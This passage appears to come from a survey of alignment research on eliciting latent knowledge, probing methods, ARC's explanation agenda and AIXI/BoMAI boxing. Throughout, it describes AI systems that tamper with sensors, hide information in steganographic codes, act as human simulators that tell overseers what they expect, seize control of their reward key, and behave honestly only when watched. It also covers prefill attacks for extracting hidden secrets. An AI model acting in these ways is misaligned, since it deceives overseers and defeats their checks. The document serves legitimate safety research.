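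The researchers thought this package could plausibly work in simple cases, where the main difficulty is translating between two models of the world. They thought it would almost certainly fail for large models that learn or optimize internally. For example, a predictor might train a smaller model to simulate certain objects quickly, and that smaller model would have knowledge of its own. The reporter would then have to solve ELK again inside the predictor. Preliminary ideas for this case included using imitative generalization to identify the inner learner and reveal it to people.

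### The prize contest of early 2022

After publishing the report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for new strategies. A strategy could win without solving ELK if it survived every counterexample ARC had listed, so that defeating it would require a new assumption about the world. ARC summarized the counterexamples as nine features of a possible world, and a strategy had to work when all nine were present. In such a world, translation can be arbitrarily complex, the predictor is huge but has a short description, and tampering may leave no trace that any later action would reveal. Entrants could also argue that some of the features were impossible or contradicted each other.

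Four proposals made before the contest received retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000. Several pre-contest proposals relied on extra sensors or experiments, and Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains how they could fail. If people see readings from hidden sensors before they label the data, a human simulator can learn to predict those readings too. Developers could instead train a model to forecast what any sensor would show if they installed it. But the training data would cover only sensors that exist, so the model might treat a question about an imaginary sensor as a sign that something strange had happened to the data.

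Experiments to expose tampering have a different weakness, because an experiment can itself tamper with the equipment and produce alarming results in a normal vault. One could instead look for a short sequence of actions that makes the situation look suspicious, since revealing old tampering should take fewer steps than creating new tampering. In an example from the same ARC post, an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps tampering can be exposed in N steps. Exposing 200 steps of tampering therefore takes 10 steps, but exposing 2,100 takes 200, which is more than a small act of new tampering would take. Under this test, the most heavily tampered vault looks the safest.

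The last of these proposals compares hidden tampering with similar actions that lead to visible tampering. It fails if small changes to the actions prevent the tampering altogether. In an extreme case, an AI might install a device that cuts its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code chosen in advance. Changing any one action would then prevent the tampering, leaving no visible tampering to compare with the hidden kind.

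The first round of the ELK contest covered 30 proposals from 25 people. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), eight people won a total of $70,000. Holden Karnofsky's entries would have won another $15,000, but he was ineligible as a member of ARC's board. ARC received 197 proposals in all, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody received the $50,000 offered for the most promising new ideas. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but it had already considered most of the approaches. One entrant's post, *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, described the contest as mostly a way for ARC to find researchers to hire. ARC said a major purpose was to help people understand the problem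 well enough to contribute.

Many entrants tried to reward informative answers. Since the human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, a developer could reward reporters whose answers change with the rest of the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a random seed. Suppose a person watching the footage would think there is a 70% chance that the diamond is safe. The reporter turns the predictor's state into a number between 1 and 100 and answers "yes" if the number is at most 70. Its answers depend on the predictor's state, but they contain no more information about the diamond than the human simulator's.

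A stricter version requires the answers to be useful to a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal values. An engineer could have implemented this in 2022 by training the two models together, but the models could then develop a hidden code. If a reporter can choose among 16 wordings with the same meaning, each answer can carry four extra bits. Developers can restrict the wording and check the answers for consistency, but a reporter may still hide information in details that people cannot verify. Even the answer about tampering could be part of the code. The Alignment Research Center accepted that this counterexample required a further pessimistic assumption and awarded prizes to entries proposing the strategy.

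In another proposal, part of the predictor is a helper that reasons in human terms. The predictor can save effort only by giving this helper a useful description of the world, but that description need not be true. The reporter could describe an imaginary room with a computer in the corner, running exactly the calculation the predictor needs. The helper would then work out what the computer shows, which would be useful even though the room was made up.

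Other entrants hoped to recognize the human simulator from its internals. The simulator has to contain a model of human thinking, so another model might easily learn to predict human behaviour from its internal values. The counterexample is a simulator with its computation so scrambled that finding the human model in it is harder than learning one from scratch. If translation is complex enough, the scrambled simulator can still be the simpler reporter.

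Sam Marks, who won the largest first-round prize, $20,000, proposed that a reporter's answers should change smoothly when the world does. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then halves the time on each later attempt. On the tenth attempt, raising the screen takes about two thousandths of a second and fits between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost the same, but the human simulator suddenly stops reporting the theft on the tenth. A penalty on sudden changes should therefore favour the translator.

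A small change in the world is hard to define. The obvious measure is a small change in the predictor's internal values, which an engineer could have coded. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change with a large effect, and an honest translator would have to change its answer abruptly. Requiring a smoother predictor does not clearly help, because a small change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later.

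Requiring the reporter to change smoothly during training has a similar problem. Some entrants proposed training a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalizing only the change from one reporter to the next. A direct translator for a simple predictor would then need only small updates. This would formalize a common hope among machine learning researchers that a model trained to be honest early will stay honest. But a new predictor may begin to model the world in a second way that has little influence on its forecasts at first. In the Game of Life, it might add a model based on moving objects to one based on cells. The reporter has to translate the new model from the start, and it may be simpler to attach a human simulator for that part. The reporter would then answer honestly or dishonestly depending on how the predictor stored the relevant fact.

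Several proposals limited which of the predictor's values the reporter could see. A reporter that chooses which values to read can take the same shortcut as in the careful thief's case, reading only enough to predict what people will believe. Fixing the values in advance prevents this, but a predictor may store the same kind of fact in different places. Showing random subsets to many reporters works only if some subsets are large enough for translation but too small for human simulation. If human simulation needs far fewer values than translation, such subsets may not exist.

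Another strategy makes the smallest change to the predictor's internals that reverses one of the reporter's answers, reruns the later part of the computation, and checks whether the other answers still make sense. For instance, if the reversed answer is that the diamond was stolen, the reporter should also answer that the pedestal is empty. A bad reporter could defeat this check by monitoring one small part of the predictor for signs of editing. The smallest edit would then be to write a description of the imagined change into that part, and the reporter would generate the answers a person would expect given that change.

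The Alignment Research Center also received many suggestions for better training data. One was to train the reporter on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth, but it might learn to imitate an evaluator only slightly better than the best one in the data. Simulated worlds would provide true labels, but building a wide range of realistic simulations was prohibitively hard, and a reporter that was honest in simulation might not be honest in reality. Requiring many reporters to agree helps only if some are already direct translators.

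### Looking for the normal reason

Christiano and colleagues had a few ideas without clear counterexamples, mainly because the ideas were too vague. They were probably most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the vault at 10 minutes to still be there at 11. Both kinds of reporter would meet this expectation, the direct translator because something in the predictor links the two moments, and the human simulator because it searches for stories that people find consistent. A developer who could trace the reason for the consistency might be able to tell the two reporters apart, but the researchers had no precise definition of a reason.

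The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later proposed a strategy that starts from a similar idea in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It would use examples without tampering to find the normal reason why the diamond appears in the predicted footage, then test whether the same reason applies to a new plan. If the diamond appears because of a screen, the normal explanation should fail, even if nobody can say what replaced it. A programmer would first need a definition of an explanation that a computer can find and check inside a neural network. ARC later described a related problem, formalizing the "presumption of independence", as open and central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is roughly the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to connect them.

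## Experiments that took up the ELK problem, and what they could not test

An experimenter who trains a reporter has to grade its answers, but ELK concerns questions whose answers no human knows. Researchers who wanted measurable results therefore chose questions they could answer themselves, such as whether a film review was positive, and arranged for the model's output, the sensors or an invented character's opinion to be wrong. A method succeeded if it still recovered the correct answer. The relevance of such a success to ELK depends on whether a human simulator would have failed the same test.

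### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth inside a language model without giving their method any correct answers. Their contrast-consistent search (CCS) writes out each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers record the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, as it processes each text. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the last word alone no longer distinguishes the two groups.

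They then train a probe, which in this case is a weighted sum of the activations squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The probe's output is meant to be the probability that a text is true. If it gives p⁺ to the "Yes" text and p⁻ to the "No" text, the loss for that question is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)².

The sum in the first bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that always gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

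CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The result closest to ELK came from prompts that began with a series of wrongly answered questions. These prompts had little effect on most models, but they lowered the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations evidently still held the right answers when its output had become less reliable.

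But the loss measures only consistency, and many things besides truth are consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any rule for answering questions with yes or no corresponds to a probe with the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe could follow the rule "answer yes if the question has an even number of letters". It would give 1 to the "yes" version of an even question and 0 to the "no" version, and do the reverse for an odd question, so both terms of the loss would be zero.

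In ELK's vault example, with the invented figures used earlier, the direct translator gives the diamond a 2% chance of being in the vault, so its two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.98, and its loss is 0.0004. The human simulator gives it a chance of more than 99.9%, for a loss below 0.000001. CCS would slightly favour the simulator, because the deceived observer is more confident than the predictor.

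The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, or even that a weighted sum of activations can express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In one, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review. On the largest model they tested, the accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods at judging the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, the prompt introduced an expert called Alice and stated her opinion of each review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. (They may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice, as the researchers pointed out.)

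A subtler version of the experiment left out Alice's opinion on the question. Instead, it gave the model examples in which she answered wrongly about companies, because she disliked capitalism, and correctly about everything else. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers about companies, although all the probes had the same training data and differed only in their random starting values. The other unsupervised methods remained accurate in this version.

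Alice is the closest thing in these experiments to a human simulator. A linear probe is too simple to compute what a person would believe, so it can only extract such a belief if the network has already computed it. The reporters that worried Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, could contain a whole model of human thinking. The probe's simplicity may not help much with language models, though. Farquhar and colleagues argued that a model trained to predict text from the internet would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so adding more consistency requirements to the loss would not exclude them.

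*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the assumption behind the original method, CCS, which is that truth is the most prominent difference left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" has been removed. Whether this holds depends on how a particular network stores a particular set of texts. It could hold for film reviews but fail for the hidden screen, where nobody has the correct answers needed to check.

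Probes trained on correct labels did well in all the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. These probes need someone to supply the labels, which becomes difficult when the model knows more than the labellers.

### Planted errors and false measurements

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used labels only where people could trust them. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so for 27 + 41 he accepts 78 and rejects 68. They trained eight base models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

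In the most demanding test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured how often a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method, which was trained without any prompts that mentioned Bob, scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the difference between those two scores.

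CCS recovered 54% of the difference when it used the same easy questions, but only 15% when it used all of them, although its supposed advantage was that it could learn from questions nobody can label. It was also sensitive to the wording and layout of the questions. When Mallen and colleagues varied these in a test on one model, Mistral, CCS fell from 67% to about zero, while the best method with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

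These experiments reproduce the form of the ELK problem quite closely. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer is the same as what the model is about to output, so a probe could fit the training labels by tracking either one. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed choosing the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well as it does at its best layer.

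In this set-up, though, the errors are in the model's output, not in what humans believe. People know that 27 + 41 is 68, so a probe that reported the beliefs of a well-informed person would have scored perfectly, even with Bob in the prompt. The "hard" questions were hard only by a proxy, such as the size of the numbers or how few people live in a city. Mallen and colleagues explained that in a domain where human experts really struggle, they would have had no ground truth to measure progress against.

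They also tested a simple form of anomaly detection, which looks for signs that a model is working in an unusual way. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far other questions fell from it. The best versions scored 0.95 on average at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones, without having seen any of Bob's. Because this kind of detector measures unfamiliarity rather than falsehood, it would catch a model that switches to a new way of lying, but it might also flag one that reaches correct answers in a new way.

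In measurement tampering, an AI system makes the sensors show success whether or not it has succeeded, as with the screen in the vault. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built test problems for detecting it in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. According to Mallen and colleagues, Roger's team trained models to predict several imperfect indicators of an outcome. A detection method could learn only from examples where the indicators were right, and then had to predict the real outcome where they might be wrong.

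A reporter that trusts the sensors fails this test, so of the early experiments, this one is closest to the original story. The experimenters still knew the real outcomes, so a reporter that reasoned like a person who had been told about the trick would pass. Unlike the quirky models, the models in these benchmarks were not trained on the true outcomes. This is more realistic, but if a method fails, the model may have had no knowledge to elicit. Roger and colleagues suggested building more and better benchmarks next, and training an AI that acts on its own so that researchers could measure success more directly.

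### Secrets that an auditor has to extract

By 2025 researchers were working with conversational models, which they could ask to conceal something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model replied in ways that fitted a female user but, when asked, denied knowing her gender. Another language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret. The researchers gave it tools, some of which used only the audited model's text while others read its internals.

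Prefill attacks, which use only text, were the most effective tools in all three settings. The auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. If those words begin a confession, the most natural continuation is often the secret. Many of the other techniques also did better than simple baselines.

This result is useful for auditing deployed models, but it provides little information about the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues described. The models had learned to deny the secret, and a few words were enough to get around the denial. The secret was a simple fact in human terms and affected what the model wrote, so an attentive reader of many replies might have guessed that the model was treating the user as a woman. The vault's predictor, by contrast, may not have learned to conceal anything. It holds information about the screen in a form that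 nobody has learned to read, and an answer forced out of it could still be the human simulator's answer.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a similar project from November 2025, which tested methods for eliciting honesty and detecting lies on a varied set of deliberately dishonest models. Variety matters because a method can succeed on one model by exploiting the way that model was made. The researchers still need an answer key that shows which statements are lies.

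### Models that report on other models

A linear probe gives one number, but researchers have also built reporters that answer in sentences, as the reporter in the vault was supposed to do. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes LatentQA (2024) and Activation Oracles (2026), which train a decoder to interpret a model's activations. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) mentions further work from 2026 that trains models to read activations or weights. For that paper's own experiments, researchers gave a network's weights to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, which had no special training for the task and in most tests was not allowed to run the network.

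A decoder of this kind is very nearly the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined, and it faces the same ambiguity, since someone or something has to supply the right answers for its training. A large language model can also work out what an informed person would say more easily than a linear probe can, because it can do a lot of reasoning of its own and was trained on a lot of human opinion.

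*Split Personality Training* instead trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the main persona has left out. The second persona has direct access to the model's internal states, and the paper cites earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do. This access could make a direct translation easier to learn. The training data is still limited, however, because the developer can reward the persona only for revelations that someone can confirm.

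*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the direct translator and the human simulator by name. During training, the model is told how good each evaluator is and learns to produce answers for evaluators of different quality. After training, the developer asks it to answer for an ideal evaluator, hoping that it has learned how answers change as oversight improves and can continue the trend.

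ARC's objection to similar entries in its 2022 contest still applies, because the model may learn to satisfy an evaluator only slightly better than the best one in its training data. Researchers can test one step of the extrapolation by holding back their best evaluator and checking whether the model anticipates that evaluator's judgments. They cannot test the step to an ideal evaluator this way, because no such person exists to supply the judgments.

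### What an answer key rules out

To score a method for eliciting knowledge, researchers have to be sure that the model has the knowledge, that its ordinary output does not reveal it, and that they know what it is themselves. Planting the knowledge by training is a convenient way to meet all three conditions. If the knowledge isn't planted, a failed attempt is hard to interpret, because the model may never have known the answer. But planting cannot reproduce the counterexamples to the ELK strategies, because they depend on facts that nobody can state, and researchers can plant only facts they can state.

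| Test | Reporter that would fail | Human-like reporter that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with misleading prompts | One that repeats the model's output | One that answers as an informed reader would |
| Quirky models | One that predicts Bob's mistakes | One that answers as a person who can add |
| Measurement tampering | One that believes the sensors | One that reasons as a person who knows the trick |
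| Secret knowledge | One that repeats the denial | One that infers the secret from the model's replies |

Planting also affects how the knowledge is stored. Mallen and colleagues compared two ways of training Bob's mistakes into a model. Their best method recovered 76% of the difference after training that made only small, restricted changes to the weights, and 69% after ordinary training of all the weights. The gap is modest, but only the planting method had changed. Knowledge that a model picks up by itself over months of training could be easier to find than knowledge planted in either way, or much harder.

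A stronger design withholds the answers from some people but not others. Mallen and colleagues describe this as "sandwiching", an approach that Bowman and colleagues used in 2022. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model grade the result. The experts will notice if a reporter imitates the non-experts, but a reporter that imitates the experts gets full marks, and the experiment does not show what it would do with a question that the experts cannot answer either.

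Researchers could also ask about things that nobody knows yet, such as next month's measurements, and check the answers later. That would be a fair test of knowledge that later events can confirm. But waiting would not help with one of the worst-case features ARC listed, which was tampering that leaves no trace for any later action to reveal.

None of these experiments distinguishes a direct translator from a human simulator when no human knows the answer. They are better at ruling out methods. CCS tracked Alice's opinion and the word "Banana" on questions with known answers, which is a good reason not to rely on it when the answers are unknown. The successes are evidence that networks often store truth in a form that simple tools can find, even when the output is false. The results are encouraging to anyone who expects this to continue as models improve, but they do not meet the worst-case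 standard.

### ARC's turn to explanations

After the contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) took a different approach. In November 2022 it proposed a form of anomaly detection that needed a formal notion of explanation, unlike the statistical version tried on the quirky models. ARC hoped to find that notion in heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument gives a best guess that a further consideration can overturn, whereas a proof has to be right. For example, if one part of a network is active on 10% of inputs and another on 20%, a reasonable first guess is that both are active at once on 2%. The guess changes if someone then finds a connection between them.

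The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the programme as combining mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a network do, with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system behaves as required. ARC wanted the certainty of formal verification, or something near it, from mathematical explanations weaker than proofs.

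Heuristic arguments can also estimate the probability of events that are too rare to observe, a use ARC was studying by 2024. For example, a model might misbehave only if a scrambled version of its input equals one particular 40-digit number. If the scrambling is good enough, nobody can find the input that triggers this, but treating the scrambled number as random gives an estimated probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁰.

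### Estimating behaviour from the weights

From 2025 this work centred on what the Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls the matching sampling principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account by one of ARC's researchers, explains it. Researchers usually estimate a network's average behaviour by sampling, which means running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. A mechanistic method makes the estimate by analysing the network's computation. The principle states that for every type of network and every degree of precision, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks of that type with random weights.

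For example, suppose a single unit of a network outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Calculus gives the exact average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by sampling would take about 340,000 inputs to bring the typical error down to 0.001. In a network with many layers, ARC's method works out summary statistics such as the mean and variance for one layer, uses them to estimate those of the next, and continues to the output.

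ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is not to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The same account illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores total +30. A sampler divides 30 by 1,000 and estimates 0.03. A mechanistic estimator treats every unchecked number as equally likely to score +1 or −1, so it divides 30 by 2³⁰ and estimates about 0.00000003.

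The rule matters for oversight because a deceptive model may behave perfectly on every input its developers try. Someone relying on samples would conclude from a million harmless outputs that harm is rare. Under ARC's rule, those outputs are almost no evidence about the model's other outputs, and the estimate has to be based on how the model works.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that a method from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) beats sampling on one family of networks. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are among the simplest neural networks, and "random" means untrained. The paper conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other estimation method if it is also given the history of how training produced the weights. If so, one could estimate how often one chess program would beat another without having them play.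 ARC has since opened a public contest for better algorithms on random MLPs. Anyone can check an estimate against a very large sample, whereas judges in the ELK contest had to decide whether anyone could imagine a counterexample.

A random network has learned nothing, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit. To apply the method to trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs to detect the structure that training adds to the weights and pass it to the estimator as advice. An ARC researcher wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC plans to watch the whole training process, because cryptography suggests that a finished network's weights could be too scrambled for anyone to recover the structure from them.

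David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, examined the difficulties in a series of posts in 2025. One concern in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* and the discussion below it is how the search for explanations will choose what to explain. It has to explain any scheming in the network, even if the scheming contributes nothing to the network's measured performance, but explaining everything else that contributes nothing would take too much effort. A participant who had rejoined ARC replied in 2026 that the answers had become much clearer and bolder, though not necessarily more comforting.

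The estimates also become harder to check as the events become rarer, and the method is meant for very rare events. If a trained model would cause a catastrophe once in 10¹⁵ uses, no one could feasibly test it enough times to confirm the figure. Researchers would have to trust the estimator because it had been right about more common events, which is again an inference from cases where the answer is known to cases where it isn't.

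### What remains of ELK at ARC

The plan partly addresses the problem of a predictor that knows more than people do. Any new fact a model learns in training is supposed to enter the advice given to the estimator. If a harmful plan depends on chemistry that no human knows, the estimate of its consequences would take that chemistry into account. People would need only the final probability, without having to understand the chemistry or receive a truthful report about it.

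They would also have to define the event whose probability they want. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center lists this definition, a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, among the agenda's requirements and considers it the most neglected part. If the function scores what the cameras show, a perfect estimator will give the plan with the screen an excellent score. The researcher acknowledges this in footnotes and names anomaly detection as a possible way to tell a good world from one that only looks good because someone has hacked the cameras.

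Anomaly detection, the part of ARC's programme that would solve the vault problem, is mostly on hold. According to the same account, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work, although some colleagues remain optimistic.

The Alignment Research Center now describes its work on its website as theoretical research on formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour. Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, does not name ELK in his announcement, *Returning to ARC*, but the problem is still recognizable in one of his examples. In it, understanding why a model's predictions are accurate in training would help predict that it "only tells the truth when it believes it is being trained". He also still thinks explanations could help developers reward a model for the right causes and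 not just the right observations. ARC had not spent much time on this recently, because he expects finding explanations at all to be the bottleneck.

Christiano considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that explaining a network's behavior is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. The current bet is specific enough to be proved wrong, so if it fails, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

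## AIXI and the boxed myopic agent

The ELK strategies are meant to reveal what a trained model knows, while schemes built on AIXI are meant to ensure that the agent gains nothing by escaping its overseers. These schemes start from equations that describe what an agent would do with unlimited computing power. Nobody can run such an agent, but its definition is exact enough for researchers to prove theorems about it.

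### Two equations

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. One equation defines its beliefs:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ), summed over all hypotheses ν.

The other defines how much future reward the agent can expect after a history h:

V(h) = the maximum over actions a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) × (r + V(hae)), summed over all percepts e.

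AIXI takes the action that gives this maximum. The symbols have these meanings:

- h is everything the agent has done and perceived so far, a is its next action, e is the percept that follows, and r is the reward in e. The history hae is h with a and e added.
- ν is one hypothesis about the environment. It is a program that gives the probability of each series of percepts if the agent takes a given series of actions. The sum includes roughly every environment that a computer could simulate.
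- w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. The usual choice is 2 to the power of −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν.
- ξ is the mixture, the weighted average of what all the hypotheses predict. ξ(e | h, a) is the mixture's probability for the history including e, divided by its probability for the history before e. This division carries out the update by Bayes' rule.

If one hypothesis takes 20 bits to write down and another takes 30, the shorter one starts with 1,024 times as much weight. If the longer one gives each percept a probability of 0.9 and the shorter one gives it 0.5, the longer one has more weight after 12 percepts.

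V appears on both sides of its equation because the value of an action depends on what the agent will do next. Written out in full, the equation alternates between a maximum over the actions the agent can choose and a sum over the percepts it might receive, until the end of the agent's lifetime, after which V is zero. If the lifetime has no fixed end, the agent gives later rewards less and less weight so that the total stays finite.

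The part of AIXI that forms beliefs adapts Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s. Leike and Hutter cite a guarantee for Solomonoff induction. If a predictor that knew the true probabilities from the start would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most about √E more, up to a constant factor.

### Why the mixture is incomputable

Some programs run forever without producing another percept. No general method can distinguish them from slow programs, because that would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. Someone could run all the programs in parallel and add each one's weight when it reproduced the history. The total would never fall, but nobody could tell how much weight was still missing.

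Suppose that after a trillion steps, the programs that predict a reward next have a total weight of 0.003 and those that predict no reward have 0.001. The estimated probability of a reward is then 75%. An 8-bit program that is still running has a weight of 2⁻⁸, or about 0.0039. If it later reproduces the history and predicts no reward, the estimate falls to 38%. If it never finishes, 75% may have been right. The prior also gives some probability to the percepts ending, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out for Solomonoff's version.

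With enough time these estimates settle, so the predictions are limit computable. AIXI's choice of action is harder to compute, and Leike and Hutter give two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and calculating the values to more digits never confirms the tie, so the preferred action could keep changing. An agent that accepts any action within, say, 0.01 of the best avoids this. The second reason applies only to agents with an unlimited lifetime. Hutter's original definition of value counted only futures in which the percepts never stop, and even a limit computation cannot check this. The step-by-step equation above avoids the problem.

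The equations also place the agent outside its environment, sending actions in and receiving percepts, although a real agent would run on a computer inside that environment. Researchers still disagree about how much this matters.

### What AIXI would do with its reward

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) explains why a developer who could run AIXI would fail to supervise it by rewarding good work. One of AIXI's hypotheses is that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. This hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If AIXI can find a plan to take control of that key and keep people away from it, the plan may bring more reward than any amount of honest work.

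Suppose AIXI has 1,000 steps left and can earn an average reward of 0.8 per step by doing its tasks, for a total of 800. A plan to seize the key has a 90% chance of success, and success would give a reward of 1 at every step. If failure gives nothing, the plan is worth about 900, so AIXI chooses it. The agent's reasoning is correct, so better learning would not help.

### A room with one door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), published at the AAAI conference in 2020, presents BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a variant of AIXI for which such a plan would be worthless. "Unambitious" means that the agent has no reason to seek power in the outside world, and "asymptotically" means that the proof covers only the long run.

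BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward. The steps are grouped into episodes, and BoMAI is myopic, meaning it tries to maximize only the reward of the current episode. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of zero.

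The safety argument is that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator has left. By then the episode is over and its rewards are fixed, so nothing that happens outside can raise the total BoMAI was maximizing. The plan worth 900 to AIXI therefore adds nothing for BoMAI.

Cohen and colleagues included a human operator to score tasks that no program can score, such as proposing a research agenda, not as a safety measure. The proof assumes that no information leaves the room while the door is closed. They sketched a design with nested boxes of glass and concrete, which they thought a nation or a large company could afford, but the theorems depend only on the assumption, not on this design.

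### One world-model and a mentor

Like AIXI, BoMAI updates its hypotheses by Bayes' rule. AIXI then plans by averaging over them, but BoMAI picks the most probable world-model at the start of each episode and chooses the actions that would earn the most reward if that model were true. This matters for safety because an average always gives some weight to hypotheses in which outside events affect the reward, and the one model BoMAI picks may not include any such effect.

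An agent that always follows its current model may never learn that something else works better. Many reinforcement learning systems deal with this by occasionally trying random actions, which could be harmful and does not guarantee learning in a complicated world. BoMAI instead hands control of a whole episode to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, and learns from what happens. Later AIXI-based agents also defer to a mentor. The probability that the mentor controls an episode is

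p = min(1, η × IG),

where IG is the information that BoMAI expects to gain from such an episode and η is a positive constant that its designers choose. Information gain measures how far the agent's beliefs are likely to move, both about the world and about how the mentor behaves.

For example, suppose BoMAI assigns equal probability to two world-models and expects one episode with the mentor to show which is correct. The expected information gain is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. If η is 0.5, the mentor takes over with probability 35%. Once BoMAI is 99% sure of one model, the expected information gain is at most 0.056, so the probability falls to 2.8% or less.

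### How often the mentor has to help

The first theorem says that these probabilities are square-summable. If pᵢ is the probability for episode i, then

the expected value of Σ pᵢ² ≤ η × Ent(w) / (w(πʰ) × w(μ)) < ∞.

Here μ is the true environment, and πʰ is the mentor's policy, the rule by which the mentor chooses actions. Their prior weights are w(μ) and w(πʰ). Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, which measures how uncertain the agent is at the start.

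Cohen and colleagues prove this using a limit on how much the agent can expect to learn. Since p is at most η × IG, p² is at most η × p × IG. The product p × IG is the chance of calling the mentor multiplied by what the agent would learn, and is no more than the total information it expects from the episode. The sum of that information over all episodes cannot exceed the agent's initial uncertainty, which bounds the sum of p² that the agent itself expects. The true world and mentor are one case in the agent's average, so dividing this bound by their prior weights gives a bound on the sum expected in the true world with the true mentor.

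A probability of 1/i satisfies the theorem, since the squares add up to about 1.64. The mentor would then control about 14 of the first million episodes. A probability of 1/√i does not satisfy it, because the squares add up without limit. The theorem does not show that the mentor's involvement ever ends completely, but the designers suggest dismissing the mentor once they are satisfied with BoMAI's performance.

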